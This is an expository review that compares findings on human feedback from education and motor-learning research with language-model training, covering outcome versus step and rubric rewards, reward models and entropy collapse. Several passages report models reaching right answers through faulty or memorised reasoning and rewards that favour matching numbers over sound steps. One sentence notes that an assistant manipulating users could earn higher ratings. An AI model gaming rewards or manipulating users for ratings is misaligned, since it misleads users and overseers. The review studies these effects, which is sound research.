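Some advice about when to give feedback relies on the fact that people forget over time. A model's weights don't change while nobody trains it, but later training can overwrite what it learned. Jiang and colleagues review studies that found that even a modest number of edits to a model's stored facts can damage its performance on unrelated questions. Feedback in the context stays fully available until the conversation ends, and is then lost unless someone saves it.

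### Prior knowledge

Every learner knows something before the feedback arrives, which makes prior knowledge a promising candidate for a finding that carries over. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, tested its role with children of about eight who could not solve problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. They taught a randomly chosen half of the children a correct method: add up one side, then count up from the number on the other side until the two sides match. The other half practised comparing sums. All the children then solved twelve problems, and half of each group heard after every problem whether their answer was right. These were the average scores on the test that followed:

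| | No feedback | "Right" or "wrong" after each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught the method | 18% | 50% |
| Taught the method | 81% | 62% |

The same verdicts helped children who had not been taught the method and harmed those who had. The children were randomly assigned to learn the method or not, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain this result.

The children's own accounts of how they solved the problems suggest that exploration was partly responsible. With feedback, both taught and untaught children tried more kinds of wrong method. This search helped the untaught children. Without feedback, nine of 22 had used the same wrong method on all the harder problems, and with feedback none did. The taught children already had a method that worked, so searching mostly gave them practice in wrong methods.

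In a second experiment, every child learned the method and the feedback included the correct answer. Average scores were 83% without feedback and 78% or 71% with it, depending on when the children received it. The significant difference was in how many children got everything right.

Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest two other possible causes. Redundant feedback may take up working memory, or being told an answer is wrong may threaten the self-image of a child who expected to do well. The children's ratings of difficulty and of themselves supported neither explanation. But 82% of the children gave themselves the best possible rating, so these self-ratings could hardly have detected a threat to self-image.

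#### The prediction for weak and strong models

If this moderator carries over, right-or-wrong feedback should help weak models most and do little for strong ones, or even make them worse.

Group-relative training follows a different pattern, because it needs both successes and failures in the same group. With eight answers per problem, 8% of groups contain both when the model's success rate is 1% or 99%, 57% when it is 10% or 90%, and 99% when it is 50%. A model that always fails, as the untaught children did at the start, learns nothing from verdicts alone. If a model always succeeds, redundant verdicts are harmless because they cause no update. Updates from other problems could still disturb what it knows, but the cause would be interference between tasks rather than a search for new methods like the children's.

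Models that read their feedback seem to fit the prediction better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their repair experiment with a larger model too, Gemini 3 Flash. The "extra" columns show how many of the errors that each model missed without feedback it could repair with feedback:

| Feedback | Qwen3-8B: repaired | Qwen3-8B: extra | Gemini 3 Flash: repaired | Gemini 3 Flash: extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
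| None | 49.2% | – | 86.3% | – |
| There is a problem | 59.5% | 20% | 89.7% | 25% |
| What the problem is | 65.9% | 33% | 92.8% | 47% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 62% | 95.6% | 68% |

The large model repaired a larger share of its errors than the small model did at every level of detail, so it was, if anything, better at using feedback. The small model gained more, up to 32 percentage points compared with at most 9, as the prediction suggests, but the large model had few errors left to repair.

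The experiment also couldn't have revealed the harm that Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson found. Every answer contained an error, so the feedback was never redundant, whereas the children who had been taught were mostly told they were right.

In the self-distillation experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, however, the advantage of rich written feedback over bare verdicts grew with model size. A stronger model has less to learn, but its greater ability to use comments may outweigh that.

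Even for people, it is uncertain whether prior knowledge makes feedback more or less useful. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback works better on familiar and simple tasks, and remark that the people who need it most probably benefit least. In the study of chemistry students, feedback on correctness was associated with faster learning at every level of prior knowledge. Kluger and DeNisi's findings may be compatible with Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's, since the former compared different tasks while the latter varied knowledge within a single task. But a developer who wanted to borrow a rule from this research would first have to decide which finding to follow.

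### A framework for carrying findings over

Borges and colleagues are more optimistic. They merged 15 influential models of feedback from education research into a framework for language models, called FELT after its four components:

- **Feedback** covers the content of a message, its source and its timing.
- **Errors** are the kinds of mistake that the task allows. A guess calls for different feedback from a systematic misreading.
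- **Learner** covers prior knowledge, which for a model means its size and pretraining, and the method by which it takes in feedback.
- **Task** covers the difficulty, the instructions and whether there is a fixed set of correct answers.

They divide the content of feedback into four areas: how the learner did, what a good answer looks like, how to proceed, and background information. They describe the form of a message along ten further dimensions, such as granularity, style and whether the message is positive or negative.

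Borges and colleagues already concede much of this case in their framework. They leave out motivation, emotion, the sense of control and feedback about the self because they think these do not apply to current language models. They also treat the source of feedback as part of its content, since a model has information about who is commenting only if the text includes it.

They admit that the rest is theory. The effect of timing on language models still needed testing, and they had only conjectured that all ten content dimensions matter. They suggest that if a component fails its test, the failure may show where models learn differently from people. Sceptics could accept FELT as a list of hypotheses.

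The first version of the paper by Borges and colleagues included a small test, which the final version omits. GPT-4 summarised 50 news articles about research and revised each summary after receiving either a reference summary or a description of what a good summary needs. They found that both helped and that the description helped more. But one author did all the scoring, and neither kind of feedback referred to what GPT-4 had written, so the test was closer to a comparison of instructions than of feedback.

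Later experiments cover parts of the list. The repair experiment varied how much detail the feedback gave, and more detail helped both models. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) varied the guidance that agents received for a task. More concrete guidance raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 0.7 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 6.7, while a worked example changed both by about a point. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but the interval for concrete guidance with GPT-5.5 ran from −10 to +12 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

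The most direct test of FELT's content dimensions used people. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write feedback on biology questions for 321 high-school students. The feedback was either a plain explanation or an explanation with one added emphasis, and most of these emphases came from FELT. After a wrong first answer, students who read the plain explanation got the next attempt right 64% of the time, more often than any other group. Adding concrete revision steps, knowledge beyond the question or encouragement significantly lowered that rate.

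The result for revision steps is awkward for FELT, because Borges and colleagues list actionable advice among the main requirements for helpful feedback. But the result may partly reflect how Furuhashi and colleagues cleaned their data. They excluded messages that hinted at the correct answer, and nearly a third of the excluded messages came from the version with revision steps, so the analysis may have lost some of that version's most useful advice.

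## Whether step rewards change what is learned

A solver can misread the pencil problem and still reach the correct answer. For example, a solver might write, "A quarter of 240 is 60, so the shop takes 60 dollars." Here 60 is the number of broken pencils, which happens to equal the number of dollars the shop takes. A program that checks only the final answer gives this solution full marks, although anyone who read it would reject it.

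A fair test of step rewards needs to measure both accuracy, the share of problems with the right final answer, and soundness, the share of those right answers that contain no faulty step. If step rewards make the reasoning sounder at the same accuracy, they teach something different from outcome rewards, whereas if they raise only accuracy, they teach the same thing faster. Supporters of local feedback expect sounder reasoning. People who think whole-answer judgement is enough can reply that wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so outcome rewards will remove most of them.

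That reply is weaker if solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged every step of about 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B had written to hard mathematics problems. Half of the 388 solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, and half of all steps in the solutions with a wrong answer were correct.

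### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the pencil problem.

In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset. On the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then marked the steps of 200 right-answer solutions from most versions:

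| Training | Who picks the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
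| Reinforcement from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With a majority vote, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the outcome-trained model more often reached a correct answer with a faulty step. It did so on about 15 out of 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the imitating model. In one case, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the correct number of face masks.

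The ranges in brackets show how much the raters disagreed. The low figure counts only solutions in which both raters saw an error, and the high figure counts those in which at least one did. The imitating model does better on both figures, so the ordering doesn't depend on how strict the raters were.

However, imitation trains the model on demonstrations of good reasoning, while a step mark judges the model's own reasoning. A human solution gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from, compared with one to four for a final answer. The large difference in soundness is therefore mostly evidence for demonstrations rather than step marks.

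Uesato and colleagues also tested step marks by training a process reward model on human labels. When it was used to select among the imitating model's solutions, 3.5% of those with right answers contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% for an outcome reward model. When the reward models also supplied the reward for further training, the figures were 3.8% for the process reward model and 3.4% for the outcome reward model. Both gaps are far smaller than the raters' disagreement, so step marks made no measurable difference to soundness here, though the process reward model learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from a copy of the outcome reward model.

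The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can detect a wrong step more easily than it can work out the answer itself and compare the two. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps to reach the right answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, however, may get better ratings for it, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score manipulation highly.

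#### What the 14.0% and 3.4% compare

The best-known result from this work, reported in its abstract, is that reasoning errors among right answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The full results don't support crediting this drop to process-based feedback, although He (2022) did so in an article for the news site Synced.

The 14.0% error rate is from PaLM-540B, a Google model that was given a few worked examples in its prompt but was not trained on the task. The 3.4% is from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model after imitation, reinforcement learning and selection among 96 solutions. The two results therefore differ in model, training and selection method. The reward model behind the 3.4% was trained on final answers, so that result used no human step labels. It did use human solutions in the imitation stage, but without that stage the outcome reward model still reduced the error to 5.5%.

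### Step labels as a way to choose answers

OpenAI used far more step labels and harder problems the following year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake.

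A process reward model built on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. It ranked finished solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Its top-ranked solution had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. An outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

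The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The small reward models all trained on the same solutions, but some learned from the large model's marks on each step, others from its verdict on the whole solution, and others from an automatic check of the final answer. Those trained on step marks did better by a clear margin. Because the step marks and the whole-solution verdicts came from the same model, this is good evidence that the level of detail in feedback matters when a model is learning to *judge*.

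The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues report measures accuracy in selecting solutions, so it is not evidence about a model that is learning to answer. They deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, and graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers. They did not train a solver on the step scores and then read its reasoning.

The result also seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which both kinds of reward model did about equally well. Lightman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the number of labels. In their own data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage appeared when step labels were also plentiful. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the later finding by Gan and colleagues that adding human step labels to outcome labels hardly improved the choice among finished answers.

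It is also unclear how far such results extend beyond mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether models trained this way can find errors in medicine, law or language, where the steps of reasoning are less obvious.

### A small model with more right answers and worse reasoning

In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained the answering model itself. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and group-relative training on GSM8K. The reward was automatic:

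R = λ × (steps that match the reference ÷ all steps written) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)

A step matches if its result equals the expected intermediate result in the dataset's own solution. The weight λ sets the share of the reward that comes from steps. Palandye and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and looked at the reasoning on 45 of them:

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps that match | Difference in length from the reference, in steps |
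|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| Process only (λ = 1) | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |

Process-only training gave the highest accuracy, ten points above outcome-only training. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that it also produced reasoning with "higher step validity and lower deviation from ground-truth chain length", but their table shows the opposite on both measures. Process-only training produced valid reasoning, meaning a chain without contradictions or unsupported jumps, on about 10 of the 45 questions, compared with 18 after outcome-only training and 25 before any training. The gap between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the fall from 25 to 10 is much harder to explain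 that way.

One possible cause is that the reward compares a solution's numbers with those in one reference solution and ignores the sentences around them. For the pencil problem, the reference results are 240, 60, 180, 30 and 60. A solution could contain all five and lose no reward for also claiming that the shop sells the broken pencils. But if a solver correctly works out that two boxes' worth of pencils are broken and six are left, both steps count as wrong because neither 2 nor 6 is in the reference. The reward therefore favours solutions that contain the expected numbers, whether or not their reasoning is consistent. GPT-4o sorted the errors by type and found frequent contradictions in the process-trained model's solutions, which fits this explanation.

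If the model had learned to hit the reference numbers, its share of matching steps should have risen. The table instead shows that it fell to 0.64 on the 45 questions after training. It is still unclear whether this is because those questions are unrepresentative or because the measure differs from the reward used in training.

The accuracy gap also calls for some caution. Each condition is a single training run, and the dip below outcome-only training at λ = 0.1 may reflect variation between runs, though Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict at that setting. In GSM8K, the last intermediate result is normally the answer itself, so process-only training still rewards correct answers.

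As written, the formula combines the step matches into one number per solution, which group-relative training applies to every token. The experiment therefore changed what the reward measured but not how finely it was assigned during training. It still shows that accuracy and soundness can move in opposite directions, and that a reward for "steps" can make the reasoning worse.

### Larger models, with soundness measured separately

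Two studies of larger models help to separate the effect of reading the reasoning from the effect of scoring it in small pieces.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two ways, each with a single holistic score per solution. One score depended only on the final answer. For the other, a reward model read the whole solution and gave it 0 to 10 points against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that problem by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro later checked whether the trained models' right answers came from sound reasoning.

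The kinds of fault among right answers changed considerably:

| Fault in a solution with the right answer | After outcome reward | After rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Miracle step": a jump to the right result without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| A skipped condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
| An unproven assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

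Harmless errors became more common, probably because the model showed more of its working and so had more chances to make mistakes. Miracle steps seem to come partly from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the outcome-trained model answer without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. An outcome reward reinforces miracle steps because it rewards a correct answer whether the model remembered it or derived it.

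The rubric-trained model also solved more problems. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer rose from about 58% to 84%, and the chance that at least one reached the right answer through sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. So the reward changed what the model learned without any step scores. Mang and colleagues also found that their rubric model was better than an existing process reward model at detecting right answers with bad reasoning. The rubric model scored 0.69 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, while the process reward model scored about 0.38.

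Some of this success may be specific to the test. The rubrics targeted the same faults that Gemini later counted, and Gemini wrote the criteria and checked the results. Human experts mostly agreed with its checks and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, which makes the result more credible. But nobody knows how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from a stronger teacher model.

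Xie and colleagues come closer to a test of grain, because both of their main conditions use rubrics. In one, the model gets a single rubric score for the whole answer. In the other, a judge model ties each criterion to a step, and only the tokens of that step receive the resulting reward. These are the average accuracies over six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
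| Final answers only (best method) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per answer | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores on steps | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Applying the rubric scores to individual steps, rather than giving the whole answer a single score, raised accuracy more than introducing the rubric did. The gain from step scores was also larger on problems with longer answers, where credit assignment should be harder. On a set of olympiad problems, the gain over a single rubric score was 0.7 points on the fifth of problems where the untrained model wrote its shortest answers and 13.4 points on the fifth where it wrote its longest. The step version also scales its rewards differently, so scoring individual steps may not account for all of these gains.

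There is much less evidence on soundness. Xie and colleagues report that the share of problems with a right answer and entirely correct steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. That measure combines accuracy with soundness, and it comes from one attempt at each of 30 AIME problems. With the single rubric score, 12 answers were right and 10 of those had sound steps, while with step scores, 14 were right and all had sound steps. The improvement in soundness therefore amounts to two fewer right answers with flawed steps. This part of the comparison also does not include a model trained only on final answers.

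The models' behaviour differs more clearly in a larger sample of 960 attempts at the same problems. The model trained with a single rubric score repeated steps or kept correcting itself in 48.1% of its solutions, compared with 26.5% for the model trained with step scores. These figures describe how the models write, and a solution can loop without containing a false step. Still, the difference is hard to explain as simply more of the same improvement.

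Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made models worse at abductive reasoning, which means inferring a cause from its effects. Giving a fifth of the reward for following the expected reasoning reversed this decline. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many step rewards tested helped, across three model sizes and two datasets. The researchers divided solutions by sentence, line or explicit marker, and scored the parts with a language model, with rules or by the model's uncertainty. Any step reward that looked plausible suited only one kind of task. DeepSeek's team had similar trouble defining and checking steps for R1.

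These experiments favour a judge that evaluates the reasoning over one that checks only the answer, but they are less clear about whether that judge needs to score each step. The same may be true outside mathematics, since the local rewards that Wu and colleagues tested also used more specific criteria than the holistic reward.

### Process comments to students

Education researchers have found something that sounds similar. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) combined 116 tests of feedback given to students through software. The average effect was 0.41, or 0.23 after correcting for publication bias. Feedback about the process seemed to help more than feedback about the task. When the researchers considered several properties of feedback together, its focus predicted the results best.

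Comments on surface strategies had an average effect of 0.53, but this was based on only nine tests. Comments on deep strategies, which should change how students think, had an average effect of 0.09 over 29 tests, with a confidence interval that included zero. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Brummer and colleagues also found the largest effect for simple feedback such as "right" or "wrong" (0.64) and the smallest for feedback that gave the correct answer with an explanation (0.21). That reverses the order in the 2015 meta-analysis of computer-based feedback. They suggest this may be because they didn't separate simple recall from harder tasks.

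Even a solid advantage for process comments would be weak evidence about step rewards, which are feedback about the task in Hattie and Timperley's sense. The closest thing to a process comment in the experiments on models is a rubric criterion such as "check that x isn't zero before dividing", and the model receives even that only as part of a score. The student studies measured performance, so they can't show whether students who did better had reasoned better. To find out, researchers would have to grade students' working separately from their answers, as Uesato and colleagues did for their models.

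## Whether detailed and frequent feedback helps once it is withdrawn

Some psychologists have argued since the 1980s that constant or detailed feedback raises people's scores during practice but leaves them worse off when they have to manage without it. Suppose a tutor corrects every wrong step as a student works through twenty problems. By the end, nearly all the student's answers are right. But the student may never have practised noticing a mistake alone, and nobody will point out mistakes in the exam.

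If they are right, this counts against local feedback, because marks on every step are more frequent and usually more specific than a single verdict. Scores during practice would also be a poor guide to which feedback taught the most.

### The guidance hypothesis

Some practice conditions improve performance only while they are in place, and others produce a lasting change. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, reserve the word "learning" for the lasting change. To measure it, experimenters wait until temporary effects have worn off and then give every group the same test. A retention test repeats the practised task after a delay, and a transfer test changes the task. Trainers seldom run either test, and their trainees' opinions are no substitute. In one study of keyboard skills, people preferred the practice schedules from which they learned least.

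Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter applied this distinction to feedback in a 1984 review, whose central idea became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt guides learners to the right response, but they come to rely on it. Schmidt and Bjork suggest several ways this could happen. The feedback may become part of the task, so removing it disrupts performance. It may stop learners from paying attention to how a movement felt, which would otherwise help them learn to detect their own errors. Or it may lead them to correct something on every attempt, so they never settle on a stable movement.

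Testing the hypothesis requires a delayed retention test without feedback, and few early experiments had one. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) point out in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that some of the experiments that did had another flaw. Every learner received feedback ten times, so those who received it on every attempt had ten attempts, while those who received it on a tenth of their attempts had a hundred. The second group remembered the movement better, but it had also practised ten times as much.

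Later experiments kept the amount of practice equal. Two that Schmidt and Bjork describe became standard evidence for the hypothesis:

- Learners practised an arm movement with two changes of direction and a target duration. They saw their timing errors after every attempt, or in a graph after every 5 or every 15 attempts. Feedback after every attempt gave the smallest errors in practice. Two days later, without feedback, the group that had seen a graph after every 15 attempts made the smallest errors.
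- One group received feedback on every attempt and another on half of them, often at first and then less and less. They did about equally well in practice, but the second group did better on the delayed test. It did so even when the test itself included feedback on every attempt, so its advantage wasn't just that it was used to working without feedback.

The graphs still covered every attempt, so the first of these experiments changed the timing of feedback as well as its frequency. Schmidt and Bjork also cite a study of people learning the programming language LISP, in which less frequent feedback lowered performance during practice but improved retention, so the effect may extend beyond learning movements.

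Other results were less clear, including some from the same researchers. In Schmidt and Shapiro's first experiment, 48 students tried to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group received feedback on all 102 attempts and another on every third. Two days later, the difference between the groups was far from significant. The whole project included several more experiments, and its summary still reports that less frequent feedback improved retention.

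### What the meta-analyses found

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer's *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* combined 40 studies. On average, reduced feedback lowered accuracy in practice by 0.21 standard deviations but raised it by 0.22 on tests at least a day later. This at first looked like support for the hypothesis, which predicts such a reversal.

However, researchers who find no effect often don't report the numbers that a meta-analysis needs. Marschall and colleagues had to exclude 44 studies for this reason, so they counted how many of those had reported the predicted result. On late retention, 15 of the 25 included studies had found the predicted advantage, compared with 4 of the 23 excluded ones. Adding three studies with no effect would have lowered the average from 0.22 to below 0.2, their threshold for a small effect, and the count shows that many such studies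 exist. The advantage also appeared only in simple laboratory tasks, not in sports skills, and was largest, at 0.55, after more than 90 practice attempts.

A later preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, was also short of data because most of the 74 eligible articles did not report what it needed. The researchers asked the original teams for data and measured values from published graphs, and ended up with 37 studies of 1,145 people. Reduced feedback had an advantage of g = 0.21 on delayed tests and 0.06 on immediate ones, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.47).

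The largest analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* by McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021, published in a journal in 2022), covers 61 papers and 2,228 people. Reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, on immediate tests or on delayed tests, and the effect did not change significantly between these stages. Results varied widely between studies, and none of the study characteristics that McKay and colleagues examined explained why.

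The reversal could still exist. In the smaller analysis, a p-value of 0.47 for a difference of 0.15 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.6, which includes substantial effects in either direction. McKay and colleagues also conclude that the individual experiments, which averaged about 30 people per comparison, were severely underpowered. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment with 15 people in each group would detect it about one time in twelve, and the estimates from those detections would be much too large.

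So the evidence can neither confirm nor rule out a principle that textbooks present as fundamental. Researchers still build on it. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning*, for example, introduces it as the accepted pattern. Marschall and colleagues conclude only that coaches needn't comment on every attempt. That seems reasonable, since halving the feedback does no clear harm on average, though the studies could easily have missed a small harm.

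Less frequent feedback may not help people retain hard tasks. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who learned an unfamiliar coordination of the arm joints retained it better after feedback on every attempt than after feedback on half of them. The researchers suggest that task complexity explains this, because the studies that favour reduced feedback mostly used simple movements. In one experiment, Wulf, Lee and Schmidt (1994) found that less frequent feedback helped people learn the rhythm of a movement, but that those who had received constant feedback on its duration were more accurate when they had to perform it at a new overall speed.

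Help that does part of the work for the learner may be riskier than information about errors. In *The extent and arrangement of assistance during training impacts test performance*, people learned an unusual way of moving a computer mouse. Those who had constant assistance did better in training than those who had none, but did worst on the unassisted test. Those whose assistance gradually faded did best on the test. A tutor gives this kind of assistance by writing step 3 for the student, but not by marking it wrong.

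Tutoring research provides a rough check on the stronger claim that detailed feedback does harm. Students in these studies normally take the final test without the tutoring program, so the measured gains from step-based tutoring persist after it is withdrawn. Much smaller effects on standardised tests suggest that the gains carry over less well to different tasks.

### Specific feedback in a management simulation

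The claim concerns detail as well as frequency. Goodman, Wood and their co-authors studied specificity, and argued that detailed feedback teaches trainees less about working independently because it spares them the experience of getting things wrong. In the pencil problem, a student who hears "subtract the 60 first" never finds out where selling 60 pencils leads, or learns to tell from a strange result that something went wrong earlier.

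Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, found that more specific feedback improved performance in practice, but that the benefit didn't last or carry over to a modified task. Trainees given more specific feedback also explored less. This fading is a weaker effect than the reversal the guidance hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that trainees with more and less specific feedback may have learned equally well in different ways.

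Later that year, Goodman and Wood (2004), in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, reported that the effect depends on what trainees are learning. Specific feedback helped them learn how to respond when things were going well but hindered them in learning how to respond when things were going badly. This fits the idea that people learn to handle the situations they meet in practice. However, Goodman and Wood claim only that exposure to these situations partly explains the benefit, and they make no such claim about the harm, which matters most to the argument here.

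In a third experiment, Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011), *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, 48 trainees thought aloud while they worked on Furniture Factory, a computer simulation of management. Those given less specific feedback reasoned more explicitly and encountered difficult conditions more often. Explicit reasoning and exposure to difficult conditions together influenced how well trainees did on the transfer task, and affected what they learned about the task, not simply how much.

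#### Less exploration, or better exploration

Exploring less is a loss only if the exploration was useful. In *Errors, Feedback, Learning and Performance*, Gardner and Wood (2009) distinguished between changing one thing at a time and changing several at once. Their 48 students managed five simulated workers through twelve weekly orders, deciding on jobs, goals, instructions and rewards. A student who changes one thing about a worker can see its effect, but a student who changes the job and the goal together can't tell which mattered.

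All the students learned how fast their team had worked. A second group also learned which kinds of decision had been wrong, and a third was told the right decisions as well. These are the averages for the first six orders:

| Feedback | Speed, as % of standard | Single changes (0–30) | Confounded changes (0–120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 97 | 5.9 | 40.8 |
| Result and location of errors | 96 | 5.8 | 42.4 |
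| Result, location and correct decisions | 109 | 7.3 | 31.9 |

Students who received the correct decisions made fewer changes overall, but a greater number of informative ones. Less exploration can therefore mean fewer haphazard changes. In a second experiment, Gardner and Wood presented errors to some students as opportunities to learn, which increased haphazard exploration and worsened performance.

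The feedback in the middle row of the table is the closest here to marking the steps of a solution, and knowing where the errors were did not help. With only 16 students in each group, though, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The three groups also did equally well on a final quiz about the rules of the simulation, so the third group's better performance came with no measurable gain or loss in knowledge. But the quiz did not test how students would have run the factory after the feedback stopped.

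#### Errors in single actions, success in whole sequences

Whether feedback is positive or negative may also matter. In *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, Ohlsson (2003) asked people to continue patterned sequences of letters and varied whether feedback covered a single action or a series of actions with a common goal. Negative feedback worked best on single actions, and positive feedback worked best on whole series.

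One explanation is that "wrong" leaves the learner more to work out than "right" does. A learner told "right" only has to do the same again, and when the feedback covers a whole series, it confirms every action at once. After "wrong", the learner has to find both the mistake and a replacement, which is much easier when the feedback refers to a single action. If so, fine-grained feedback is worth the extra effort mainly where the learner has failed.

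### Variety in a model's answers

A language model receives no reward once training ends, so an ordinary benchmark already tests it without feedback. The accuracy gains that Xie and colleagues found with step-level rubric scores therefore persisted after the feedback was withdrawn.

Feedback is still present when a reward model selects the best of many finished answers, as in most of the results of Uesato and colleagues. A model that trains with critiques in its input can also become dependent on them in the psychologists' sense, a problem self-distillation is meant to solve.

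Exploration has a closer counterpart, because a model in training learns only from answers that it happens to sample. Researchers usually measure how varied those are by their entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the options for the next token. For two options at 50% each, H is 0.69. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20, and if one option is certain it is 0. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that models tend to check and correct their own work where entropy is high, and that rare solutions also appear there.

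Training on checkable final answers lowers entropy, often drastically. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links this collapse to less varied answers and worse calibration (the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well). *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes models that settle on one standard way of solving each problem as training continues.

Ordinary accuracy scores may not show the loss. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time before training, then solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its accuracy on a single try rises from 30% to 45%. But if it has 16 tries at each problem, the share of problems it solves at least once falls from nearly 100% (1 − 0.7¹⁶) to 50%. According to *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained on verifiable rewards often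 beat the original model on one try but fall behind it when both have many.

This resembles what Goodman and colleagues saw in trainees. But detailed feedback can't have caused the models to narrow their answers, because they did so under outcome rewards, which are about as unspecific as feedback can be.

#### How step marks could narrow or widen the choice

In a group of eight solutions to the pencil problem, five subtract the broken pencils from 240, and four of these reach the right answer, 60 dollars. The other three subtract the two broken boxes from eight, leaving six. This method is just as valid, but the model is less practised at it, and only one of the three solutions is right.

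With outcome rewards, the group's average is 0.625. The advantages of the five subtraction solutions add up to 4 × 0.375 − 0.625 = +0.875, and those of the three box solutions to 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = −0.875. Training therefore makes counting boxes less likely, even though it is a valid method. Even if both methods were equally reliable, more of the rewarded answers would use the more common one. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes group-relative training as repeatedly reinforcing the answers in which the model is already most confident.

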